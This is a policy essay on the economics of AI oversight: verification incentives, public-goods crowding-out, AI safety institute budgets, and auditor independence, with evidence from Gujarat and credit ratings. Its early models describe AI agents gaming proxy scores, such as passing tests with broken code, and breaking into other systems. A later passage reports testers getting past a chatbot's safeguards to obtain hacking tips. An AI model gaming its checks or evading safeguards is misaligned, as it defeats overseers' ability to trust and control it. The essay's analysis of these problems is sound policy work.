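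This is a serious concern, but its size depends on how much the errors overlap. The model assumes a large penalty rather than estimating it. The penalty should be smaller if the checker is a different kind of system, or if a correct answer is easy to recognise. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can check without understanding how the AI found them. In areas like that, cheap automation doesn't necessarily grow faster than verification. The argument is stronger for tasks such as corporate strategy, where no one can quickly tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

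### Can companies buy too much verification?

Both models predict that companies will verify too little. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reaches a less definite conclusion. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent's objective rewards the firm's profits, but also a "proxy score" that the owner doesn't care about. For example, a coding agent might earn credit for passing a test even if its software doesn't work. The agent therefore diverts some of the capacity from useful work to raising its proxy score.

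An agent that earns undeserved credit costs its owner money. The owner therefore has a reason to pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make undeserved credit harder to earn, even if no regulator or customer asks for it.

Owners may even buy too much verification. An owner deciding whether to buy more expects useful output to rise and wages to stay the same. But if every firm buys more, they all want more workers to go with their more productive AI. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Workers receive that money, so higher wages aren't in themselves a loss to society, but they make useful AI work less profitable, and the agents go back to diverting some of the capacity. Each owner therefore pays for a larger improvement than the firms get as a group. If this were the only effect on others, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

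Pinter adds an opposing effect that gives owners a reason to verify too little. Diverted capacity raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, and each owner ignores its own small contribution to that risk. Agents might break into other companies' systems, for example, and Pinter cites the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether owners buy too much or too little verification depends on which effect is larger.

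In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents divert about 37% of capacity, and there is about a 4% chance of a common loss that would destroy half of output. By Pinter's formulas, a little more verification would do about four times as much good by lowering risk as it would do harm through wages. Owners therefore verify too little. They could be verifying too much only if the shared risk were much smaller.

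#### Less computing, more checking

Pinter gets a clearer result when firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification and keep their total spending unchanged. The firms have less computing power, but their agents divert less of it from useful work. For a small shift, these two effects cancel out, so useful output stays the same at first. Less diversion also lowers the shared risk, which makes useful work more rewarding and raises output a little. People are better off, even in cases where extra verification with unchanged capacity would have harmed them.

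The result holds only if agents divert some capacity, diversion raises the shared risk, and that risk doesn't encourage further diversion too strongly. It also applies only to small shifts from what firms would choose for themselves. It doesn't establish that a government should subsidise verification, because firms might respond to a subsidy by changing how much computing capacity they buy. Pinter says a subsidy would need its own calculation.

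The model has not yet been tested against real data. To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked four large language models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, that chance was about 68% and 83%. Because these values are guesses by AI systems, Pinter's model is more useful for showing the direction of effects than their size.

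### Why the models disagree

The most important difference is who benefits from a company's spending. Esposito and Zhang study a shared benchmark, which they assume is worth more to society than to its producer. Catalini and colleagues assume that one company's checking improves everyone's ability to check. In Pinter's model, verification only gives an owner better control of its own agents. Without the shared risk, that verification gives other firms no knowledge or protection and affects them only through wages. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from studying different products, and a published test and a company's internal monitoring shouldn't be expected to have the same market failure.

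Predictions about how much oversight markets will supply also depend on how wages are modeled. Catalini and colleagues discuss how experts' pay might rise, but their core model takes wages and verification budgets as given. Pinter lets wages adjust and holds the number of workers fixed, which makes too much verification possible. That possibility may depend on when workers are hired, because the corresponding wage effect on investment in AI capacity disappears when Pinter has owners hire their workers before the agents act.

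Catalini and colleagues also treat verification as something that only experienced people can supply. In Pinter's model, a firm can always get more verification by spending more, though each increase costs more than the last. If experts are as scarce as the micro1 data suggest, companies that moved money from computing to verification might mostly raise experts' pay in the short run. They would get more verification only as new people gained experience.

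There is more agreement on how companies should divide their money between AI capacity and verification. Catalini and colleagues see capacity growing faster than verification as the central danger, and Pinter finds that shifting a little spending from capacity to verification raises welfare. They start from quite different assumptions, so their agreement on this point is more convincing than either model's estimate of total spending would be.

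### What self-interest does pay for

A developer has good commercial reasons to find many of its own mistakes. The best case for relying on these incentives comes from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer can pay for safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for further training of its own version. In the model, more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

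Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Winning those customers gives the agency a good reason to invest, but across the industry its gain is cancelled out by its rivals' losses. In the shared testing programme, by contrast, rivals benefit as much as the company that pays, and no company buys any testing alone. Companies will therefore pay more readily for safety that gives them an advantage than for safety that everyone can use.

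The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It earns money from safety only through the fees that agencies pay for access, and because it has to bargain over those fees, it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. It may therefore invest too little, even though only its work protects every customer at once.

The agencies' high spending offers limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, Tsoy's measure of welfare covers the market's economic outcomes but not harm to bystanders, so agencies could spend more than the industry's profits would justify and still spend less than society needs. Second, Tsoy limits the model to fairly minor errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The model supports relying on markets to reduce bad advice to customers, but it has no bearing on whether they will prevent an attack on people who have never used the product.

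Customer demand for oversight follows a similar pattern. Catalini and colleagues observe that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, where users can judge the results in seconds. They expect companies to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the company itself. Esposito and Zhang report that businesses already spend heavily on human review and on monitoring AI after deployment, because they don't trust benchmark scores to predict how it will perform. But each business does this separately and keeps what it learns to itself, so many pay to solve the same problem, and little knowledge may be shared even when total private spending is high.

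#### Harm to other people

Developers have a weaker commercial motive to provide oversight when the people harmed aren't their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are difficult to trace. It gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented to them.

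Competition can also work against oversight. According to the same report, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This is consistent with Tsoy, because competition encourages safety that customers notice and will pay for but discourages testing and other safety work that mainly takes time and protects people who aren't customers. Several leading developers have nevertheless adopted common safety measures voluntarily. The report finds only limited evidence about how well those measures work over time, so it is too early to dismiss them or rely on them.

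#### A reputation that companies share

Even a company that cares nothing for bystanders has a reason to prevent a public disaster, which would damage its reputation. But this doesn't fully fill the gap, because part of that reputation is shared with the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the situation to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A similar AI disaster could destroy public trust in every developer, including the careful ones, and bring on a new "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest decline.

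Avoiding such a disaster is therefore in every developer's interest, but the paper expects rational, self-interested companies to free-ride. It concludes that a mandate could raise both the industry's profits and public welfare. As in the example of the club of five developers, compulsion would help the industry buy the 4 units of oversight that are good for it, but more would be needed to reach the 8.8 that are good for everyone.

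### When public money replaces private money

If companies supply too little oversight, a government can pay for more, but companies may then pay for less. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyzes how large this reduction could be. One of its results, which *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the most startling, is that if a government taxes the people who contribute to a public good and spends the money on that good, their own contributions fall by the full amount of the tax.

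In the example of the shared testing programme, the club buys 4 units. Suppose the government taxes the five developers $6 million in total and uses it to buy one unit. The developers still want 4 units in total, so they buy only 3 themselves. Including the tax, they pay as much as before, and the total is still 4. A set of lecture notes, *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), shows that government provision increases the total only after it has completely replaced private provision. To reach the social optimum by direct purchase, the government would have to buy all 8.8 units for $52.8 million, even though the shortfall was only 4.8 units, or $28.8 million.

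A subsidy can fail in the same way. In the lecture notes' model, the government refunds part of each contribution from the budget it would otherwise spend on the good. Every extra contribution leaves the government with less to spend, and the total doesn't change.

These results apply only where someone is already contributing. Without a club, the developers buy no shared testing, so the first publicly funded unit displaces nothing and adds a full unit to the total. Public money should therefore achieve most when it pays for things that companies rarely buy, such as published test methods, and least when it pays for tests that a developer would have run anyway before a release.

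Displacement may also be incomplete even where companies do contribute. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni had people contribute to a public good in a laboratory and taxed some of them to help pay for it. The tax should have made no difference to the total, but the people who paid it were significantly more cooperative. Andreoni concluded that people get some private benefit from the act of contributing.

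An AI company probably doesn't get the warm feeling that a donor gets from giving to charity, but when it runs its own tests it does gain skills, early warning of problems and something to tell its customers. It gets none of these when a government institute runs the tests. The lecture notes make the same point about goods whose contributors benefit more from their own contributions than from other people's. In that case the original result fails, and public spending can raise the total.

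Other theoretical work also limits the result. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors who don't know how much the good is worth to each other. Developers are probably in this position, since they keep much of their safety work secret. The study found that a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of private money, exactly a dollar, or more. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that full displacement also depends on contributors ignoring how their decisions affect the relative prices of private goods.

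Governments and companies hire from the same small group of experts to oversee AI. A public institute that recruits twenty experienced testers may therefore raise the pay of everyone who can do that job, and some companies will then buy less testing because it is more expensive. If so, until more people learn to do the work, oversight will increase by less than one would expect from the institute's budget.

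## How much oversight capacity exists, and how large is the shortfall?

Governments publish much of what they spend on testing AI, because legislatures vote on the money. Nonprofits and developers publish less, so a global total would be mostly guesswork. Even the government figures need care, because people who quote them don't always count the same things.

### Three government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded public evaluation institutes. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The department meant this to "maintain current operations", but a flat budget buys less each year as prices and salaries rise.

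In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period. If the institute spread the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would have £100 million a year in total. The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity, but this doesn't count as oversight funding because it will pay for detecting diseases and developing countermeasures, work that sometimes uses AI but doesn't oversee it.

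The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May. DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025 to 2026.

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. It had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told House appropriators in a joint letter that Congress had given NIST as a whole $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the centre's $10 million.

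Two published comparisons of the British and American budgets give different ratios but are compatible. ABC News left out the loan and put the British budget at about eight times the American one, which fits Britain's planned £60 million (about $80 million). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included the loan and put the British budget at almost six times the American one, which fits the £66 million of 2025/26 (about $89 million). Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff, which would mean about thirty people at the American centre.

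For fiscal year 2027, the administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut it slightly further. One of IFP's suggestions is that NIST could move money to the centre from other laboratory work, but a cut of that size would leave less to move.

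Congress had not settled the matter by early December, two months into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November, and temporary government funding runs out on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for research agencies as unsettled.

A separate bill would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, authorising $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress must still appropriate the money before the centre can spend it. Transformer traces the $20 million to a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee, not to an estimate of what the centre needs. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called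 the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

The European Union's AI Office has more people than either institute, but also a much wider job. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and can impose fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

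The number of people who supervise the most capable models is less clear. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit just before the Office gained new enforcement powers on 2 August. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two counts may overlap, so the total is probably between about 40 and 80.

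### Nonprofits and developers

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, announced in October 2024 that donors brought together by the philanthropic Audacious Project had committed about $17 million to its work. That was a grant, not an annual budget, so it isn't directly comparable with the government figures.

Developers employ many of the people who test AI models, but it is hard to say how much they spend on these testers. In the best-known public commitment, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share.

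A published safety budget would also need a definition of safety spending. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all of the research cost as safety spending or none of it. Staff hours spent testing before a release, or reviewing the work of AI agents, would be harder to inflate.

Developers' total spending and revenue are much better known. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres and servers, though these also run services such as search and video.

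| Organisation | Money | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m (about $89m) | Over 100 technical staff | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| The same, as planned | £60m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period | – | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT; HM Treasury |
| US centre (CAISSI) | About $15m, including a loan | About 30 (inferred) | Fiscal 2026 | IFP; Transformer |
| The same, as requested | $28m | – | Fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
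| EU AI Office | – | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | 2026 | Agence Europe |
| METR | About $17m in grants | – | October 2024 | METR |
| OpenAI, revenue | Over $20bn, annualised | – | 2025 | Friar |
| Alphabet, capital spending | About $91bn | – | 2025 | Alphabet |

The British and American institutes together had about $104 million for a year, roughly what Alphabet spent on capital projects every ten hours. This comparison doesn't establish that the institutes have too little, because adequate oversight may cost only a small fraction of what companies spend, and its cost doesn't necessarily rise when they spend more. To find a shortfall, one has to look for necessary work that nobody is doing.

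### Costing the work

IFP estimated how much funding the American centre needs by costing each task the government assigned it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. A full version of the centre would need at least $84 million a year. A limited version, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million.

Most of the cost is staff. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. These ratios imply that the full centre would employ about 185 people and the limited one just under 60, compared with about 30 now.

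The shortfall in fiscal 2026 was therefore $11 million or $69 million, depending on whether one thinks the country needs the limited version or the full one. The requested $28 million would pay for the limited version but leave the full one $56 million short. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports Obernolte's view that the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, more than the full version would cost, though he told the science committee that no one could yet know the exact amount.

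IFP signed the ARI letter asking Congress for more money, so it is an advocate as well as an analyst. But it shows its assumptions, so a sceptic can remove a task and see how much the total falls. It also considers its staffing estimates conservative for some open research problems, such as testing models for hidden backdoors. The computing allowance looks more doubtful because, at 8% of staff and overhead costs, it comes to less than $6 million for the full centre, which could be too little if thorough tests of AI agents become expensive.

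One of IFP's comparisons seems wrong. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's. Britain's centre gets £66 million a year, about 0.005% of the roughly £1.35 trillion its government spends. The same share of America's roughly $7 trillion would be closer to $350 million. That is still far more than anyone in Congress has proposed, but a ratio to government spending has the same weakness as a ratio to Alphabet's spending.

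For Europe, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* On the counts above, the EU AI Office has between a quarter and a half of that number.

People disagree less about whether oversight capacity falls short than about how large the shortfall is. The White House's science director told lawmakers that the American centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop. In Europe, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

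### Signs that work is going undone

Estimates of need rest on somebody's list of tasks. More direct evidence would come from the testing itself, and here the record is patchy.

DSIT reports that the British institute has tested more than 30 models. Calculating what share of major releases this represents would require deciding which releases are major and how thorough a test has to be. A test can be anything from an afternoon spent trying to get round a model's safeguards to a month spent studying its behaviour.

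According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none, although all of these models are American. This fits the difference in budgets, but it is weak evidence of how much testing the centre did. Developers choose whom to credit, and Transformer also reports that the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline.

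The time spent on safety testing is easier to measure than its thoroughness. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled having six months. More recent complaints about short testing windows suggest the problem persists.

A short test can still be useful. The Star describes how a team at the British institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it. Six hours was enough because the team found a flaw. If it had found nothing, nobody would have known whether the safeguards were good or the testers needed another week. Short testing windows therefore mainly weaken confidence in clean results, which are the ones developers most like to publish. A developer could measure this problem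 by letting evaluators continue after a launch and counting the serious flaws they find only then.

Evidence of tests that never happened is mostly indirect. IFP reports that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. It also says nobody has the resources to investigate some questions, such as whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have exploitable flaws. A dated list of abandoned tests, with the reason for each, would be much better evidence. It would also show how much of the shortfall more money could fix, since money can pay for staff but often can't secure access.

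Some of the American centre's problems have little to do with its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days, and the replacement resigned within months. In the terms set out earlier, such turnover lowers the oversight a body achieves without necessarily lowering its capacity.

#### Vacancies and pay

The AI Office is the clearest example of hiring trouble. It had more than 125 staff when Transformer wrote about its difficulties, and it planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Agence Europe later reported "more than 140" staff. Some recruits may have replaced people who left, but the Office seems to have grown less than it intended.

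In the United States, the law may limit hiring as well as the budget. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too, because he wasn't sure what the right number was.

Public bodies also pay less than developers. The British institute makes most of its offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension contribution. The federal salary IFP uses, $195,200, is in the same range. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to deal with severe risks from its models, at $555,000 plus shares. One senior job at one company overstates the typical gap, but IFP says the American centre would have to pay above the ordinary federal ceiling to attract senior researchers and team leaders.

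The British institute and the American centre can evidently recruit some excellent people for less than the market rate. The Star interviewed a computer scientist who had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. But the two bodies might not be able to recruit 185 such people, because those who care most about public service are likely to have applied first.

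### Comparison with nuclear power, aviation and medicines

Another way to judge an oversight budget is to compare it with what governments spend to regulate other dangerous technologies. The figures below are approximate. Those for the three older industries are for 2024, and nuclear power's revenue is the value of its electricity at wholesale prices.

| US body | Annual budget | Industry revenue | Budget per $1,000 of revenue |
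|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $945m | $31bn | $30 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office | $1.7bn | $250bn (airlines) | $7 |
| Food and Drug Administration, medicines programme | $2.4bn | $490bn | $5 |
| CAISSI | $15m | $20bn (OpenAI alone) | $0.75 |

On this measure, the American AI centre gets less than a sixth of what the medicines programme gets and a fortieth of what the nuclear regulator gets, even counting only one developer's revenue. At the medicines rate, $20 billion of revenue would support a budget of $100 million. That happens to match Obernolte's figure, but including other developers' revenue would raise the budget further.

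The comparison has serious flaws, though. The three older bodies write binding rules, license products or operators, and inspect them. CAISSI mostly tests models that companies volunteer, which is a smaller job. Its budget is also only part of what the government spends on AI oversight, because other agencies regulate particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews medical devices that contain it.

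Government budgets also leave out what companies spend to satisfy the regulator. A drug company pays for its own clinical trials, and the agency's reviewers examine the results. If AI developers paid for equally thorough tests and had to hand over the evidence, a small agency might accomplish a great deal. The agency would need to do more of the testing itself if developers could withhold the evidence.

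Revenue is a poor measure of danger. If the price of electricity doubled, the nuclear regulator's budget per $1,000 of industry revenue would halve, although the reactors would be no safer. The link is even weaker for AI, because the cost of testing a model hardly depends on how many people buy access to it. The need for testing grows with more models, new abilities and new ways of using them. The older industries' oversight budgets may not be right either. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it costs far more than its safety benefits are worth.

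### How much would it be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much people would willingly pay to lower the chance that AI kills them, whatever the money is spent on.

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices such as how much extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

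0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $86,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no one knows how to do that. In Jones's fuller model, society spends until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. He finds that under many sets of assumptions, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people alive today give no weight to future generations. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or 20,000 times CAISI's budget.

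That conclusion depends on how large the risk is and how much of it spending can remove. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,600 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.086 percentage points. The table shows this reduction as a share of the original risk.

| Risk of death from AI over ten years | Share that spending must remove, at $10m per life | The same, at $5m per life |
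|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.4% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.05% | More than all of it | More than all of it |

The two lowest rows correspond to forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade. If the experts are right, spending 1% of GDP is reasonable if it removes about a fifth of the risk, but at the superforecasters' estimate, spending that much can't be justified for the present generation alone, however well the money is spent. Counting future generations, or catastrophes short of extinction, would strengthen the case for spending.

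The value of life used here is also less reliable than it looks, because economists estimate it from small risks to a few people, such as a one in 10,000 chance of dying at work. Applying it to a 1% risk for everyone at once assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid it, which many could not afford.

The weakest input is how much risk each dollar removes, because nobody has measured it. Jones's 1% of GDP would have to cover everything that might help, including technical research and perhaps slower development. In the near term, evaluation bodies could absorb at most a small fraction of it, because so few people can do the work.

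The same reasoning is more useful at the scale Congress is discussing. Raising the American centre's budget from $15 million to IFP's $84 million would cost $69 million a year, or about 20 cents per American. At $10 million per life, this would pay for itself if it prevented an average of seven deaths a year, for example by eliminating a one in 1,000 annual chance of a disaster that would kill 7,000 people. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction could still accept that case if they believed the centre's findings would change what developers do.

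## Can auditors be independent if developers choose and pay them?

Governments can test only some AI models themselves, so private firms and nonprofits do much of the outside checking, and the developer usually decides which of them get access. In the developer-pays model, the developer also pays the auditor it chooses. Evidence from other industries suggests that this arrangement makes auditors lenient, but that different rules can make the same auditors much more honest.

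### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

A developer wants an audit report that will reassure customers and regulators, and is more likely to rehire an auditor who writes one. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. Customers and regulators can't easily tell a lenient report from a thorough one, because most of the evidence is confidential, so the auditor can please the developer without losing their trust.

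This doesn't require a bribe or even a lie. The auditor can test fewer things, accept the client's explanation of an odd result, or describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement. In simplified form, leniency pays if

added chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an auditor expects to make $5 million from a developer over the next five years, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that business by 40 percentage points. That report would cost the auditor $2 million on average. If there is a 5% chance that someone will expose a lenient report, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in business from other clients, the lenient report would cost only $1 million on average.

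If someone other than the developer assigned auditors, an auditor would no longer lose business by writing a harsh report. If outsiders re-checked enough of its work to raise the chance of exposure above 10%, leniency would cost the auditor more than it earned. This deterrent is weaker for a firm with one big client and few others, because it has little other business to lose in a scandal.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

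The best evidence on such reforms comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured pollutants in air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

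The old system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

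The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for that half:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about the re-checks but not where they would happen.
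- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to appear compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion.

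| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come simply from attracting better auditors.

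The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern suggests that honest reports changed behaviour where factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator often threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so for a small excess.

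#### Was it the money?

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a single package, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules after someone had recently re-checked their work.

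The researchers doubt that a central pool alone would have achieved much. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or hand part of it back to the factory, and still skip the measurements. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if the fees came from a central pool. Some AI reformers concentrate on the source of the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, for example, proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Gujarat evidence suggests that such a fund should also choose the auditors and pay someone to repeat some of their work.

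AI systems are harder to audit than factory emissions. An engineer who measures the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later should get a broadly similar answer, but a second AI evaluator may find that the developer has changed the model, or may reasonably disagree with the first about how dangerous a behaviour is. An AI company also takes longer to understand than a textile factory, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. But these differences also make it even harder for outsiders to judge an audit's quality, and that difficulty helped cause the problem in Gujarat.

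### Who pays for a credit rating

A change in the bond market offers a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it began charging the companies too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, but rose after the switch, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds on which the agency had more to gain from being generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

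Later studies support this. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the gap alone, because innocent disagreements wouldn't usually grow with the amount of business involved.

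They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could judge the products better, so its problem wasn't simply a lack of expertise.

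In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect payment before giving a rating. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay because it disliked the result, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. Likewise, an AI developer that paid its auditor's whole fee in advance could still choose a different auditor next time.

### Audits of large online platforms

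The EU's Digital Services Act uses a version of the developer-pays model. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one client. It also bars auditors that sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous twelve months. Platforms must publish the reports and explain why if they reject an auditor's recommendation.

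Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions about compliance with particular legal duties. Some auditors were willing to publicly criticise the platforms that had chosen and paid them, which counts against the most cynical view of the model. But no one repeated a random sample of the auditors' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, so the number of failures they missed is unknown. The European Commission's own investigations could serve as a partial check, but some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating, where a comparison would be most useful.

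The platforms also have some influence over what counts as compliance. The Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", that someone has to turn into testable criteria. The Commission's detailed rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so even an honest auditor may apply a fairly lenient test. AI developers have even more room to influence the standard, because they often write the safety policies that outsiders assess them against.

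### What AI developers have agreed to

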